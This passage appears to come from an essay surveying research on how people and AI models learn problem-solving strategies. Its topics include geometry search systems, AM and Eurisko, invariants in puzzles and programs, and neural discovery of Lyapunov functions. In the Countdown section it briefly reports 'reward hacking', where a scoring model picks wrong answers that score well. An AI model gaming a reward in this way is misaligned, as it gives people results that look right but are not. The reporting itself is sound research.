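When tested without the descriptions, the solver scored only 0.1 to 1.9 points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement on AIME appeared only when the solver was given the descriptions. Qu and colleagues report a 44% improvement on AIME in their introduction, but their table shows a rise from 37.9% to 42.5%, a relative improvement of about 12%.

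The writer did learn something useful, since its descriptions also raised the first-attempt accuracy of o4-mini, a much stronger model, from 80.4% to 85.8%. Qu and colleagues also tried to train one model to do both jobs, but it quickly lost the ability to propose descriptions during reinforcement learning. Until someone solves this, the system can find and use a better strategy for each problem, but neither model has learned to do both.

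Chen and colleagues separated choosing a strategy from solving the problem even further. Their planner, a small language model, chooses one of nine strategies before each step of another model's reasoning. Most of the strategies are forms of control, such as reflecting on the work so far, validating a result or deciding to stop. On MATH, Llama-3.2-1B solved 30.6% of problems alone and 33.3% when a 70-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as a planner chose the strategies. It solved 57.0% after being trained with reinforcement learning alongside a planner of its own size. Training without a planner failed to converge, so there is no score for ordinary reinforcement learning to compare.

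The planner also worked on a model it had not trained with. Chen and colleagues attached a trained planner with one billion weights to Llama-3.3-70B without changing the larger model, whose score on MATH rose from 77.0% to 83.2%. Venhoff and colleagues likewise improved a base model without training it, by steering it with another model's choices.

Researchers are applying the same idea to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learns to write and revise reusable instructions. After each revision, an agent tries the same task with the old and the new instructions, and the writing model earns a reward if the new ones work better. In *SIRI* (2026), an agent turns its own successful attempts into short reusable strategies during reinforcement learning. Rewarding a strategy for how much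 it helps an agent makes sense, because a strategy can read well and still be useless.

### A new strategy or an old one used more often?

A strategy is clearly new to a model if the untrained model never uses it in a very large number of attempts and the trained model does. None of these studies ran that test, but some of their results are relevant.

Song and colleagues report Avg@16, the average accuracy over 16 attempts, and Pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. For Qwen3-1.7B, training with heuristics raised Avg@16 by 4.7 points over the untrained model but Pass@16 by only 1.4. For Qwen3.5-4B, the gains were 2.9 and 0.6 points. These models mostly became more reliable on problems they could already solve within 16 attempts, which suggests that they learned to use existing strategies more often. For DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B, both measures rose by about 3 points,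 so it may have learned to solve some problems it could not solve before.

Song and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared solutions from before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the trained models used a mix of heuristics that their base models already covered. But they did not repeat this comparison for the models trained with the list of heuristics. Researchers disagree more broadly about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

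Gandhi and colleagues' experiment is the best candidate for a case where training taught a new strategy, because Llama hardly ever backtracked before priming. But 1,000 solutions to one number game seem too few to teach backtracking from nothing, and Llama had probably read some examples of it in its training text. Given the earlier finding that base models contain part of what backtracking requires but cannot use it, priming may have completed a partly learned skill, and reinforcement learning may then have taught the model when to use it.

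The distinction matters less for checking and backtracking, which are useful on many problems and fairly easy for a model to carry out once the idea comes up. It matters more for a strategy such as adding an auxiliary line, where the hard part is choosing which line to add. Song and colleagues' eleven families are about as broad as Polya's headings, so Schoenfeld's objection that names alone do not supply the narrow techniques applies to them too.

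## Does search teach strategies or replace them?

Search mostly replaces judgement about strategy with a large number of attempts. A model learns from a search only if researchers then train it on what the search found. Strategy still matters in deciding what to try. In olympiad geometry, a program gained more from a few hand-written rules about which points to add to a figure than from four times as many attempts.

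### Propose, check, keep, repeat

Polya solved the puzzle of the two pails, which hold nine and four quarts, by working backwards from six quarts in the large one. A program can solve it without that idea. It starts with both pails empty and goes through a loop:

1. Propose every possible move: fill a pail, empty a pail, or pour from one into the other.
2. Check whether the large pail now holds six quarts.
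3. Keep each new arrangement of water, along with the moves that led to it, and discard any arrangement seen before.
4. Repeat from the arrangements just kept.

Every move leaves at least one pail full or empty, so there are only 26 possible arrangements, and the program soon finds an eight-move solution. This is a simple tree search, in which each kept arrangement branches into several new ones. Afterwards the program is no better at any other problem.

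A reliable checker can replace good judgement because bad proposals then waste only time. If one proposal in 1,000 would solve a problem, a program that makes 2,048 independent attempts has an 87% chance of producing at least one good proposal, and the checker will identify it. But if the checker also accepts 1% of bad proposals, it will pass about 20 wrong answers and about two right ones.

Evolutionary search starts from a complete solution and changes it at random. *A History of Metaheuristics* (Sörensen, Sevaux and Glover, 2017) describes an early version from the 1960s that altered one solution, compared it with the original and kept the better of the two. Later versions kept a population of solutions and combined parts of them. The paper presents Polya's strategies as an influence on how a person designs a search method. The designer of the pail program, for example, had to notice that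 only the amounts of water matter.

### Early programs and their heuristics

*Report on a general problem-solving program* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) presented the General Problem Solver, one of the first programs meant to work on many kinds of problem. Newell had attended Polya's classes as a physics student at Stanford, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir. The program used means-ends analysis, choosing steps that reduce the difference from the goal. Sweller later blamed this method for beginners' slow learning.

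The pail puzzle shows a weakness of this rule. Filling the large pail and pouring from it into the small one leaves five quarts, one short of the goal. Every next move either leaves the large pail at five or takes it further from six. A program that accepted only improvements would stop there and miss the solution, which goes through a stage with one quart in the large pail. Simulated annealing, a method from 1983, addresses this by sometimes accepting a worse position, though it is less likely to accept a much worse one.

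Means-ends analysis is one general strategy that people built into a program. In 1981, Newell complained that his field had ignored Polya in an essay titled *The Heuristic of George Polya and Its Relation to Artificial Intelligence*. By then Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, was trying to get a program to invent its own heuristics.

Lenat's earlier program, AM (1976), searched for interesting mathematical concepts. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* explains that some of its heuristics suggested topics, experiments and definitions, while others judged whether the results were useful or interesting. AM added promising concepts to its vocabulary and continued from there. It rediscovered many well-known ideas in elementary mathematics but also produced some useless ones, such as an operation that tests whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer,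 "true" or "false", into a set. AM had no proof checker and used only heuristics to judge which ideas were good.

AM's progress ended because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat therefore built Eurisko, which changed and tested heuristics as well as concepts. He reported in *EURISKO* that altered heuristics were almost always useless. AM had done better with concepts, he explained, because it stored each one as a short program in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small change to a useful concept often gave another useful one. For instance, removing one test from a program that checks whether two lists are identical gives a program that checks whether they have the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number.

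This explanation gives much of the credit for AM's discoveries to Lenat's choice of language and less to the heuristics. Lenat made a similar point in his 1982 notes responding to criticism, where he called building and testing tiny Lisp programs a fundamental source of AM's power. He also put the number of rules at about 150, some of them very large, instead of the 243 he had listed. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the program's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called the program a "methodological failure" because nobody had followed it up with experiments on why it worked, which he saw as a common fault in the field. In 1987, Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* that the "automated super-mathematicians" AM had seemed to promise had not appeared.

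Eurisko's one striking success came in 1981, when it won a national tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. It used design principles that, according to the journalist George Johnson, it had found "with some help" from Lenat. How much help is unclear, so the win is weak evidence that the program could invent good strategies. A useful experiment would have been to replace the program's heuristics with random choices and see how much worse it did. Researchers in geometry eventually ran such a test.

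### Where to put the extra point

Many geometry problems become easy once the solver adds the right point or line, but deciding where to put it can be hard, as in Langley's triangle puzzle. AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model to make this decision and a deduction engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry, to do everything else.

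In a simple example, triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine first deduces everything it can from the statement but does not reach the goal. The language model then proposes a construction, the midpoint D of BC. With D added, the engine deduces that triangles ABD and ACD are congruent, because BD = DC, AB = AC, and they share the side AD. The angles at B and C are therefore equal. If this had failed, the model would have proposed another point. On harder problems, the program uses beam search, keeping up to 512 of the most promising sets of constructions at once and extending each of them.

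Geometry also has algorithms that need no such ideas. Wu's method turns a figure into polynomial equations and can in theory decide all 30 olympiad problems that Trinh and colleagues used as a test. In practice it is often too slow, and it decided only ten within 48 hours each. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results for the method, and found that it and AlphaGeometry together solved 27.

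The table shows how four systems did on these 30 problems, depending on where the extra points came from.

| Deduction engine | Source of extra points | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | None | 14 |
| | GPT-4 | 15 |
| | Fixed hand-written templates | 18 |
| | Language model trained for the task | 25 |
| HAGeo | None | 15 |
| | Random choice | 25 |
| | Hand-written rules | 28 |
| TongGeometry | None | 18 |
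| | Trained model | 28 |
| | Trained model and a second model that scores partial solutions | 30 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | None | 15 |
| | Several trained language models | 30 |

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) present HAGeo, which uses no neural network, in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their most surprising result is that adding random points solved 25 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry's trained model. They credit AlphaGeometry with only 24, because they found that one of its proofs assumes without justification that three points lie on a line.

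Random choice did so well partly because its engine was better. On the same machine, the engine took an average of 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry's, so it could check far more proposals. It could also prove that two separately defined points are the same. To prove that the point X where two lines meet lies on a certain circle, a solver can define a second point Y where one of the lines meets the circle, prove that Y is on the other line, and conclude that X and Y are the same. AlphaGeometry's original engine could not express this argument, whatever its language model suggested. The totals for different engines therefore don't show whose suggestions were better.

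### Rules against random choice

HAGeo draws the figure with actual coordinates and uses rules to find coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point. Two lines usually meet somewhere, but if a third passes through the same point, there is probably a reason, and the point may be useful in a proof. The program also looks for midpoints, reflections and feet of perpendiculars that happen to fall on another line or circle. In any triangle, for example, the midpoint between a corner and the point where the three altitudes meet lies on the circle through the midpoints of the sides. The program picks one candidate at random, repeats this up to six times, and runs the engine on the enlarged figure. If that fails, it starts again with different points.

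This is much broader than the older templates, such as "if M is the midpoint of AB and N is the midpoint of CD, add the midpoint of AD", but much more specific than "add an auxiliary element". Foster recommended teaching students tactics at about this level of generality.

A difference of three problems out of 30 is too small to show that the rules are better than random choice. Duan and colleagues therefore collected 409 competition problems that users of a Chinese app for olympiad mathematics had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The table shows how many problems each method solved with 2,048 or 8,192 attempts per problem.

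| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 | Rules, 2,048 | Random, 8,192 | Rules, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 218 | 287 |

Quadrupling the number of random attempts solved 14 more problems, while switching to the rules solved 59 more with no extra attempts. Both methods used the same engine, so this is good evidence that a strategy for choosing what to try helps more than a moderate increase in computing. The rules more than doubled the number of problems solved at difficulty 4 to 5, where random choice mostly failed.

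The comparison with AlphaGeometry is less fair because Duan and colleagues kept only 16 sets of constructions at a time, instead of the 512 in the original test, to fit AlphaGeometry's search into an hour and a half on one machine. Trinh and colleagues found that keeping only eight lowered its score on the 30 problems from 25 to 21.

Researchers devised HAGeo's strategy. The program applies it to every problem in the same way and doesn't get better at choosing points with experience, so the researchers' judgement and thousands of attempts replace the solver's judgement.

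### Searching with a trained model

AlphaGeometry2 (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*) is a good test of how much a trained model knows without search. The full system solved 42 of 50 problems, which cover all the olympiad's geometry from 2000 to 2024, and its engine solved 16 of them without adding points to the diagram. On 26 problems that need extra points, the language model solved two when limited to its most likely suggestion and nine when given 32 varied suggestions with no further search.

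The rest took a larger search. AlphaGeometry2 runs several searches at once, some wide and shallow and others narrow and deep. When an attempt fails, the engine saves any facts it proved about the original figure for all the searches to use. A student may likewise prove something useful while following an idea that does not work out.

Researchers can also train a second model to estimate how promising a partial solution is. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* reports that TongGeometry, a 2024 system, needed this scoring model to solve the two hardest of the 30 problems. On another 225 competition problems, the scoring model raised the number solved by only 3.4%, so most of the system's ability came from the suggestions and the engine.

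These systems all search for formal proofs, written in a special language for geometry so that a program can check them. In other areas of mathematics, researchers often use Lean, a general language for computer-checked proofs. Trinh and colleagues describe a similar division of work there, in which a language model supplies an idea that does not follow mechanically from the problem and a fast routine does the rest. For example, to prove that x² + 1 ≥ 2x, the main step in Schoenfeld's four-variable inequality, a model can supply the fact that (x − 1)² is never negative, and a Lean routine called nlinarith can finish the proof. That fact has the same role as the midpoint D in the triangle. Systems of this kind had mostly learned from proofs written by people, but very few formal geometry proofs existed, so Trinh and colleagues had to generate their own.

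### Training on what a search finds

Search can teach a model a strategy if researchers save the successful results and train the model on them. To make AlphaGeometry's training data, a program generated nearly a billion random figures, and the deduction engine derived everything it could about each one. Suppose a figure contains a triangle ABC with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC. The engine derives, among other things, that the angles at B and C are equal. The program traces this conclusion back and finds that the proof used D, although D isn't needed to define the triangle or state the conclusion. It then writes a training example in which the problem gives only the triangle and the solution begins by adding D.

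In effect, the program works backwards from a proof to a problem that needs an added point. This produced about 100 million theorems, around 9 million of which have proofs that include such a point. Trinh and colleagues trained the language model on all of them, then again on the 9 million. The same engine solved 11 more olympiad problems with this model's suggestions than it did alone, but only one more with GPT-4's suggestions. The trained model had therefore learned something about where to add points that GPT-4, a much larger general model, could not supply, and it learned this without seeing any human solutions.

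AlphaGeometry2 learned from about 300 million theorems, half of which had proofs that needed points added to the diagram. After 250 training steps, one of its models solved 27 of the 50 problems with search. Both systems could propose points unprompted on olympiad problems that were not in their training data, which is close to this subject's standard for teaching. But a single suggestion solved only two of 26 problems, so the models had mainly learned to make good suggestions more likely.

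*Step Back to Leap Forward* follows the full cycle from search to training and back on Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues also used. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small Llama models on 500,000 examples. Half were correct solutions, and the other half contained a wrong step followed by a special marker meaning "go back". In the second half, the models were trained to produce the correct steps before the error and the marker after it, but not the wrong step itself.

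At test time, the program sampled N attempts from the model. It kept those without the marker and could back up some of the marked ones by a step and continue from there. It then chose the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability. The table shows results for the smaller, one-billion-parameter model on targets absent from training.

| Training examples | Method at the test | Games solved |
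|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | One answer | 28.9% |
| Correct solutions only | Best of 8 answers, chosen by a separate scoring model | 40.7% |
| Correct solutions only | Best of 32 answers, chosen by a separate scoring model | 27.0% |
| Correct solutions and marked mistakes | One answer | 27.1% |
| Correct solutions and marked mistakes | 8 attempts, discarding marked ones | 67.4% |
| Correct solutions and marked mistakes | 32 attempts, with one chance to go back | 73.8% |

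Seeing marked mistakes did not help the model when it gave one answer, but it did help when the program could discard attempts the model had marked as wrong. Most of the gain came without backtracking, so the model seems to have learned mainly to recognise its own mistakes, which is part of what Schoenfeld called control, and the search then used that ability.

Yang and colleagues next collected the correct solutions the search had found, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated this three times. After the first round, the accuracy of a single answer rose by about 40 points, almost matching the search, and by the third round it was higher. This is the clearest case here of search teaching a model, because the model no longer needed the search at test time.

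The model may have become better at choosing promising combinations, or it may have learned many combinations for particular targets, all of them below 100. Yang and colleagues don't clearly state whether the problems used in these extra rounds were separate from the test problems. If they overlapped, part of the gain would be memory. They tested the method only on Countdown. The larger model, with three billion weights, did worse than the smaller one (62.0% at best on new targets). They suggest that the larger model calculated more accurately but more often failed to reach the target.

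### What search costs and where it fails

The computing time depends mainly on how fast the engine checks each attempt. HAGeo allows the engine up to 60 seconds per attempt. If every attempt took that long, 4,096 attempts on a 64-core computer would take just over an hour. For AlphaGeometry2, Chervonyi and colleagues rewrote the engine and cut its average time on 25 hard problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds, a speedup of about 340 times.

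More attempts eventually stop helping. One of AlphaGeometry2's searches worked best when it kept 128 sets of constructions, asked for 32 suggestions for each, and repeated this to a depth of four, which gave up to 4,096 figures to check at each level. Larger searches did not solve more problems. Two of the problems that the system attempted but did not solve are usually approached with techniques such as inversion, which can turn circles into lines, and its engine has no rules for these techniques. In theory it could solve both problems without them, but it would need longer proofs and more added points.

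A search also needs a problem in a form that the checker can read. AlphaGeometry2's language cannot express inequalities or problems with an arbitrary number of points, which ruled out six of the 50 problems. The other 44 still had to be translated into that language, and Gemini, Google's language model, translated 33 of them correctly.

A poor checker can make a larger search worse. In the Countdown results, the scoring model chose well among eight answers, but its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 27.0% when it had 32 to choose from. Yang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, where a method finds answers that score well without being right. With more answers, it is more likely that a wrong one will score highly. Countdown didn't need a scoring model, since a program can check the arithmetic exactly, but a search on an open-ended question with no such check has to rely on something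 like one.

Even with a perfect checker, the number of possibilities can grow too fast for a program to try them all. In the board puzzle, there are about 2.6 billion ways to play with the numbers 1 to 10 and about 6 × 10²⁹ with the numbers 1 to 20. A careful program would avoid most of this work by recognising boards it had already reached. But it would still check only one list length at a time, and no number of finished games can prove the result for every length.

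## Can students or models learn to look for invariants?

People and models often find an invariant when something suggests what kind of quantity to look for. Chess players solve a well-known chessboard puzzle more often than other people do, and a small model trained on a million examples finds hidden quantities that most master's students miss. It is much less clear whether either can learn to look for one unprompted. Researchers did not teach the strategy in the puzzle studies, and they asked for an invariant outright in the model studies.

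### A chessboard without two corners

Remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the 62 squares that are left?

Dominoes can't exactly cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and each domino covers one of each. The invariant is the difference between the numbers of uncovered squares of the two colours. It starts at 2 and stays at 2 after every domino, but it would be 0 if the board were fully covered.

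The advice "find an invariant" does little to suggest this argument. Most people would first count the squares and find no obstacle, since 31 dominoes cover exactly 62 squares. The rules for placing dominoes don't involve colour, and squared paper has no colours. *Puzzle page 85*, in the online mathematics magazine Plus, sets the same problem as tiling a princess's floor of 10 by 20 metres with tiles of 2 by 1. The solver has to imagine colours on a plain floor in order to count 98 black squares and 100 white ones.

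The hard part is thinking of colouring the squares at all. Once someone decides to use two colours and wants every domino to cover one of each, the rest is easy. If one square is black, its neighbours must be white, their neighbours black, and so on across the board. There are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ ways to colour 62 squares with two colours, but only the chessboard pattern and the same pattern with the colours swapped meet the requirement.

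Other problems need a different colouring. Suppose someone wants to fill a 6 × 6 × 6 box with 1 × 2 × 4 bricks. The volumes allow it, since 216 = 27 × 8. A three-dimensional chessboard colouring doesn't rule it out either, because there are 108 cells of each colour and every brick covers four of each. But if the solver divides the box into 2 × 2 × 2 blocks and colours the blocks alternately, 14 blocks are black and 13 are white, which makes 112 black cells and 104 white ones. Every brick still covers four cells of each colour wherever it lies, so 27 bricks would cover 108 of each, and the box cannot be filled. A student who had memorised the chessboard solution would choose the right strategy here but probably the wrong colouring.

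### Proofs without colours

In *A tough nut for proof procedures* (1964), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the chessboard as a test for theorem-proving programs. Several people then sent him other proofs. Shmuel Winograd called his own "non-creative" because it did not use an outside idea such as the colours.

Winograd starts by supposing that the dominoes cover the board. The top row has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must reach down into the second row. That leaves an odd number of the second row's eight squares, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must reach down into the third row, and so on. An odd number of dominoes therefore crosses each of the seven boundaries between rows, which makes the total number of vertical dominoes odd. The same argument for columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes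 is odd too. The total number of dominoes must then be even, which is a contradiction because covering the board takes 31.

This set off a contest for the least creative proof. Marvin Minsky's entry used the diagonals parallel to the one between the two remaining corners. The diagonal next to a missing corner has two squares, and the dominoes covering them must both extend into the next diagonal, which has three. That leaves one square there, so one domino must extend into the diagonal of four. In the same way, three dominoes must extend into the diagonal of five, two into the diagonal of six, four into the diagonal of seven and three into the long diagonal of eight. Counting from the other missing corner gives another three, so the dominoes cover only six of the eight squares on the long diagonal.

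Both Minsky's and Winograd's proofs require the solver to invent something. Minsky's comes close to using the colours, because the squares on each diagonal have the same colour and neighbouring diagonals alternate. Winograd's is further from the colours, but it still relies on a quantity that the puzzle never mentions, the number of dominoes crossing a line between rows.

The same holds for programs. Resolution, a standard proof method, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board to solve McCarthy's version in formal logic. Short proofs exist if the program may introduce new variables. These variables are like auxiliary lines in geometry, and the difficulty is choosing them.

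### What makes people notice the colours

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon used this puzzle in a 1990 study of insight. They gave each person one of four boards. One was blank, one was coloured in the usual way, and the other two had the words "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares. People with the bread-and-butter board took about half as long as those with the blank one and needed fewer hints. A plausible reason is that solvers ignore the colours because chessboards always have them, but notice the words because they are unexpected. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* cites the study as evidence that making the crucial features easier to notice raises the solution rate.

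Kaplan and Simon concluded that such problems are "nothing special". On their view, people search for a useful way to describe the problem much as they search for a useful move, and the puzzle is hard only because there are so many descriptions to try. The rival theory, representational change, holds that solvers begin with a mistaken picture of the problem and must give up an assumption to make progress. Both theories predict that odd labels on the squares will help, so the experiment does not decide between them. Beskin and Dietrich object that Kaplan and Simon's theory is unfalsifiable and adds nothing to the study of insight. Whatever the results, one can say that fast solvers found a good description and slow solvers did not.

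The labels are a hint, though, so they show that people can use the colours once something draws attention to them. Prior knowledge can also draw attention to the colours. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep*, found that chess players solved the puzzle more often than non-players. The players also reported less of an "Aha!" feeling, as one would expect if the colours came to mind easily. They struggled about as much as everyone else on the eight-coin problem, where the solver has to move two coins so that each coin touches exactly three others.

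The coin problem makes it unlikely that the chess players were simply better at puzzles. Their advantage seems to come from stored knowledge about chessboards, as Sweller's account would predict. But the solution to the coin problem is to stack coins, which involves no invariant, so the study doesn't show whether someone who has solved the chessboard would do better on the box of bricks.

### From small cases to a rule

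Small cases can lead a solver to an invariant. *On teaching mathematics to gifted students* (Shukla, 2019) describes a ten-year-old, Pragya, who learned a form of the game Nim. Two players take turns eating from a pile of apples and a pile of bananas. On each turn, a player eats one or more fruits of a single kind, and whoever eats the last fruit wins.

With some help from her teacher, Pragya listed the winners of the smallest games. With one apple and one banana, the second player wins. With several apples and one banana, the first player eats all but one of the apples and leaves the opponent in that losing position. With two of each, the first player loses again. Pragya guessed that the second player wins when the piles start equal and the first player wins otherwise. She later found that this is because the winner can leave the piles equal after every turn. Any move from equal piles makes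 them unequal, and the other player can always make them equal again, until nothing is left.

In Shukla's sample game with five apples and six bananas, both players miss this rule. The first eats three bananas instead of one. The second evens the piles at three each but later eats two bananas when eating one would have kept them equal, and loses. Equal piles are not strictly an invariant, because only one player maintains them, but the idea is close enough to make Nim a good introduction to invariants.

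This example involves one gifted child working with her teacher, so it shows only that such a discovery is possible. Small cases also help less with the chessboard problem. On a 2 × 2 board without two opposite corners, the remaining squares touch only at a point. On a 4 × 4 board with the same corners removed, placing six dominoes always leaves two squares that are not neighbours. A student would soon suspect that the task is impossible, but would see why only by noticing that the two leftover squares always have the same colour.

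David Ginat, who studies the teaching of computer science, has described a related difficulty among programming students. They can follow what each step of a procedure does, but they miss invariants because they don't ask what stays the same.

None of these studies taught people to look for invariants and then compared them with others who had the same practice. Neither Schoenfeld's five strategies nor the five in Rott and Gawlick's replication included looking for invariants. A fair experiment could follow their design, but its posttest should mix problems that have a useful invariant with similar-looking problems that do not, so that students have to decide whether to look for one.

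### Facts that stay true in a loop

A loop invariant is a fact that is true before a program's loop starts and after every pass. Suppose a program sets s and i to 0. As long as i is less than n, it adds 2i + 1 to s and then adds 1 to i. The programmer wants to prove that s equals n² at the end for any non-negative integer n. The final value of s is the sum of the first n odd numbers, which Schoenfeld used as an example of trying small cases.

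A proposed invariant has to meet three conditions:

1. It is true before the first pass.
2. If it is true before a pass, it is true after it.
3. If it is true when the loop stops, the result follows.

A program called an SMT solver can check these conditions and, when one fails, often gives a counterexample. The proposal "s is not negative" fails the second condition, because if s = 0 and i = −5, a pass makes s equal to −9. Adding "i is not negative" fixes this, but the third condition still fails, since nothing rules out s = 5 when n = 3. The proposal s = i² stays true after each pass because i² + 2i + 1 = (i + 1)². It still fails the third condition, because it allows the loop to stop with i = 4 and n = 3. With "i is at most n" added, the loop can stop only when i = n, so s = n².

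Bharti and Jalote (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, used this exchange with three OpenAI reasoning models (o1, o1-mini and o3-mini). The model proposed an invariant, the solver checked it, and any counterexample went back to the model. They tested the system on Code2Inv, a public set of 133 short C programs, each with its starting conditions and the result to prove. It solved all 133, while the best earlier method solved 107. It took one or two proposals and 14 to 55 seconds per program.

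The models succeeded on every problem in this set, and the solver verified that their invariants prove the programs correct. They needed few proposals, so they were not finding answers by chance over thousands of attempts. The problems may not have been new to them, though, because Code2Inv had been public for years and the models may have seen the programs or their invariants in training.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) took more care over this with o4-mini, another OpenAI model. A large share of its test programs came from work published after June 2024, when the model's training data ended. The researchers translated the older programs into another language, for example from C to Java. The newer programs are the better safeguard because translation leaves the invariant the same, so a model that remembered s = i² from the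 C version could use it in Java.

Other researchers study what happens after a model proposes a wrong invariant. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) studies how well models generate and repair invariants, and *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) gives the model feedback on specific mistakes in its reasoning.

Finding a loop invariant is easier than solving the chessboard puzzle, partly because the model is told to look for an invariant and does not have to choose that strategy. The program also lists its variables and the result to prove, so the model can look for a relation between quantities it has been given, whereas the chessboard puzzle gives the solver nothing that corresponds to colour.

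### Quantities that never increase

Engineers often want to know whether a system, such as a robot arm, will stay close to its resting position after a small push. In 1892 the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that it will if there is a quantity, like energy, that is zero at rest and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far from rest and never increases as the system moves. This quantity, called a Lyapunov function, can decrease, so it is not strictly an invariant. But looking for one is similar to looking for an invariant, because the solver guesses a quantity that the problem does not mention and checks how it changes as the system moves.

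In a system where x changes at the rate −x + 4y and y at the rate −x − y, the quantity x² + 4y² never increases. It changes at the rate −2x² − 8y², because the coefficient 4 makes the xy terms cancel. A more obvious guess, x² + y², fails because it changes at the rate −2x² + 6xy − 2y², which is positive when x and y are both 1.

In 2024, mathematicians had no general method for finding Lyapunov functions, only algorithms for small polynomial systems, so training data was scarce. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, generated data by working backwards, as the makers of AlphaGeometry did. They chose a Lyapunov function at random and built a system to fit it.

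This procedure can produce the example above. The program starts with the function x² + 4y², whose gradient (the rates at which it grows as x and y grow) is (2x, 8y). The motion (−x, −y) lowers the function because each part has the opposite sign to the matching part of the gradient. The motion (4y, −x) leaves it unchanged because 4y × 2x − x × 8y = 0. Adding the two motions gives the system. The program then simplifies the equations so that the original function is hard to spot.

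The function has to be hidden carefully. Alfarano and colleagues compare the task to writing problems about the roots of a polynomial. A model could read the roots 3, 5 and 7 directly from 2(x² + 1)(x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7), so the problem must show the multiplied-out form. One natural way of building their own systems would have left the size of the gradient visible in the equations, so they changed the procedure. They also made five systems from each function, hoping the model would learn which parts of a system reveal the hidden quantity.

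They then trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, solely to read a system and write a Lyapunov function for it. The table shows the percentage of systems solved when the model made 50 guesses and a separate program checked them. The tests in the last two columns differ from the main training data because the researchers generated random systems first, then used an existing algorithm to find the solutions.

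| Training examples | New systems made the same way | Random systems with a Lyapunov function | Random systems with a barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million polynomial systems | 100 | 73 | 35 |
| 1 million non-polynomial systems | 87 | 75 | 24 |
| Polynomial systems plus 300 with barrier functions | 99 | 83 | 89 |

A barrier function meets a weaker condition, since it may be zero away from the resting point. It is useful because a system that starts on one side of the barrier stays there.

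The 73% score is good evidence that the model had not merely learned to undo the procedure that made its training data. Alfarano and colleagues argue that it would otherwise have scored close to zero on systems made another way. The new systems were still small sets of polynomial equations with polynomial solutions, though, so they were fairly similar to the training problems. Models trained only on the algorithm's solutions transferred much worse, solving 10 to 15% of the systems built backwards. Their smaller training sets may be part of the reason.

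The 300 extra examples had a more striking effect. They made up 0.03% of the training set and raised the score on barrier functions from 35% to 89%. Just 30 of them raised it to 61%. The examples probably showed the model what kind of answer the new problems call for, and it could already do most of the rest, since so few examples could hardly teach the mathematics from scratch. Priming Llama before its training on Countdown had a similarly large effect.

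### Systems nobody had solved

Alfarano and colleagues also tried their models on random systems with no known answer, after discarding those that a quick test showed to be unstable. Their best model found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of the remaining 60,412 polynomial systems with up to five equations, and the best existing tool found them for 2.1%. On non-polynomial systems, for which no algorithm existed, the figures were 12.7% and 3.5%. Most random systems are unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so the unsolved systems are not necessarily failures. Nobody knows how many of them have one.

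The researchers then added 1,000 of the model's own verified solutions to its training. The share of new polynomial systems it solved rose from 9.6% to 11.9%, with little change on the other tests. Adding 5,000 gave no further gain and made the model worse at the earlier tasks, where one score fell from 84% to 72%.

The model also rediscovered a non-polynomial solution. In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published a system that always returns to rest but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. In this system, x changes at the rate −x + xy and y at the rate −y, and ln(1 + x²) + y² is a Lyapunov function. Finding a solution requires going beyond sums of squares, the obvious family of guesses. But the model's training included functions of many kinds, so logarithms were not new to it.

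For comparison, 25 first-year master's students taking a course on the subject each received three polynomial systems and 30 minutes. They solved seven of the 75, or about 9%, while the best model solved 84% of the larger collection from which these problems came. The comparison is unfair to the students, who had ten minutes per system and no program to check 50 guesses for them. The result is more informative about people, because the students failed on about nine systems out of ten even though they knew what a Lyapunov function is and that they had to find one. Their difficulty was therefore not in choosing the strategy.

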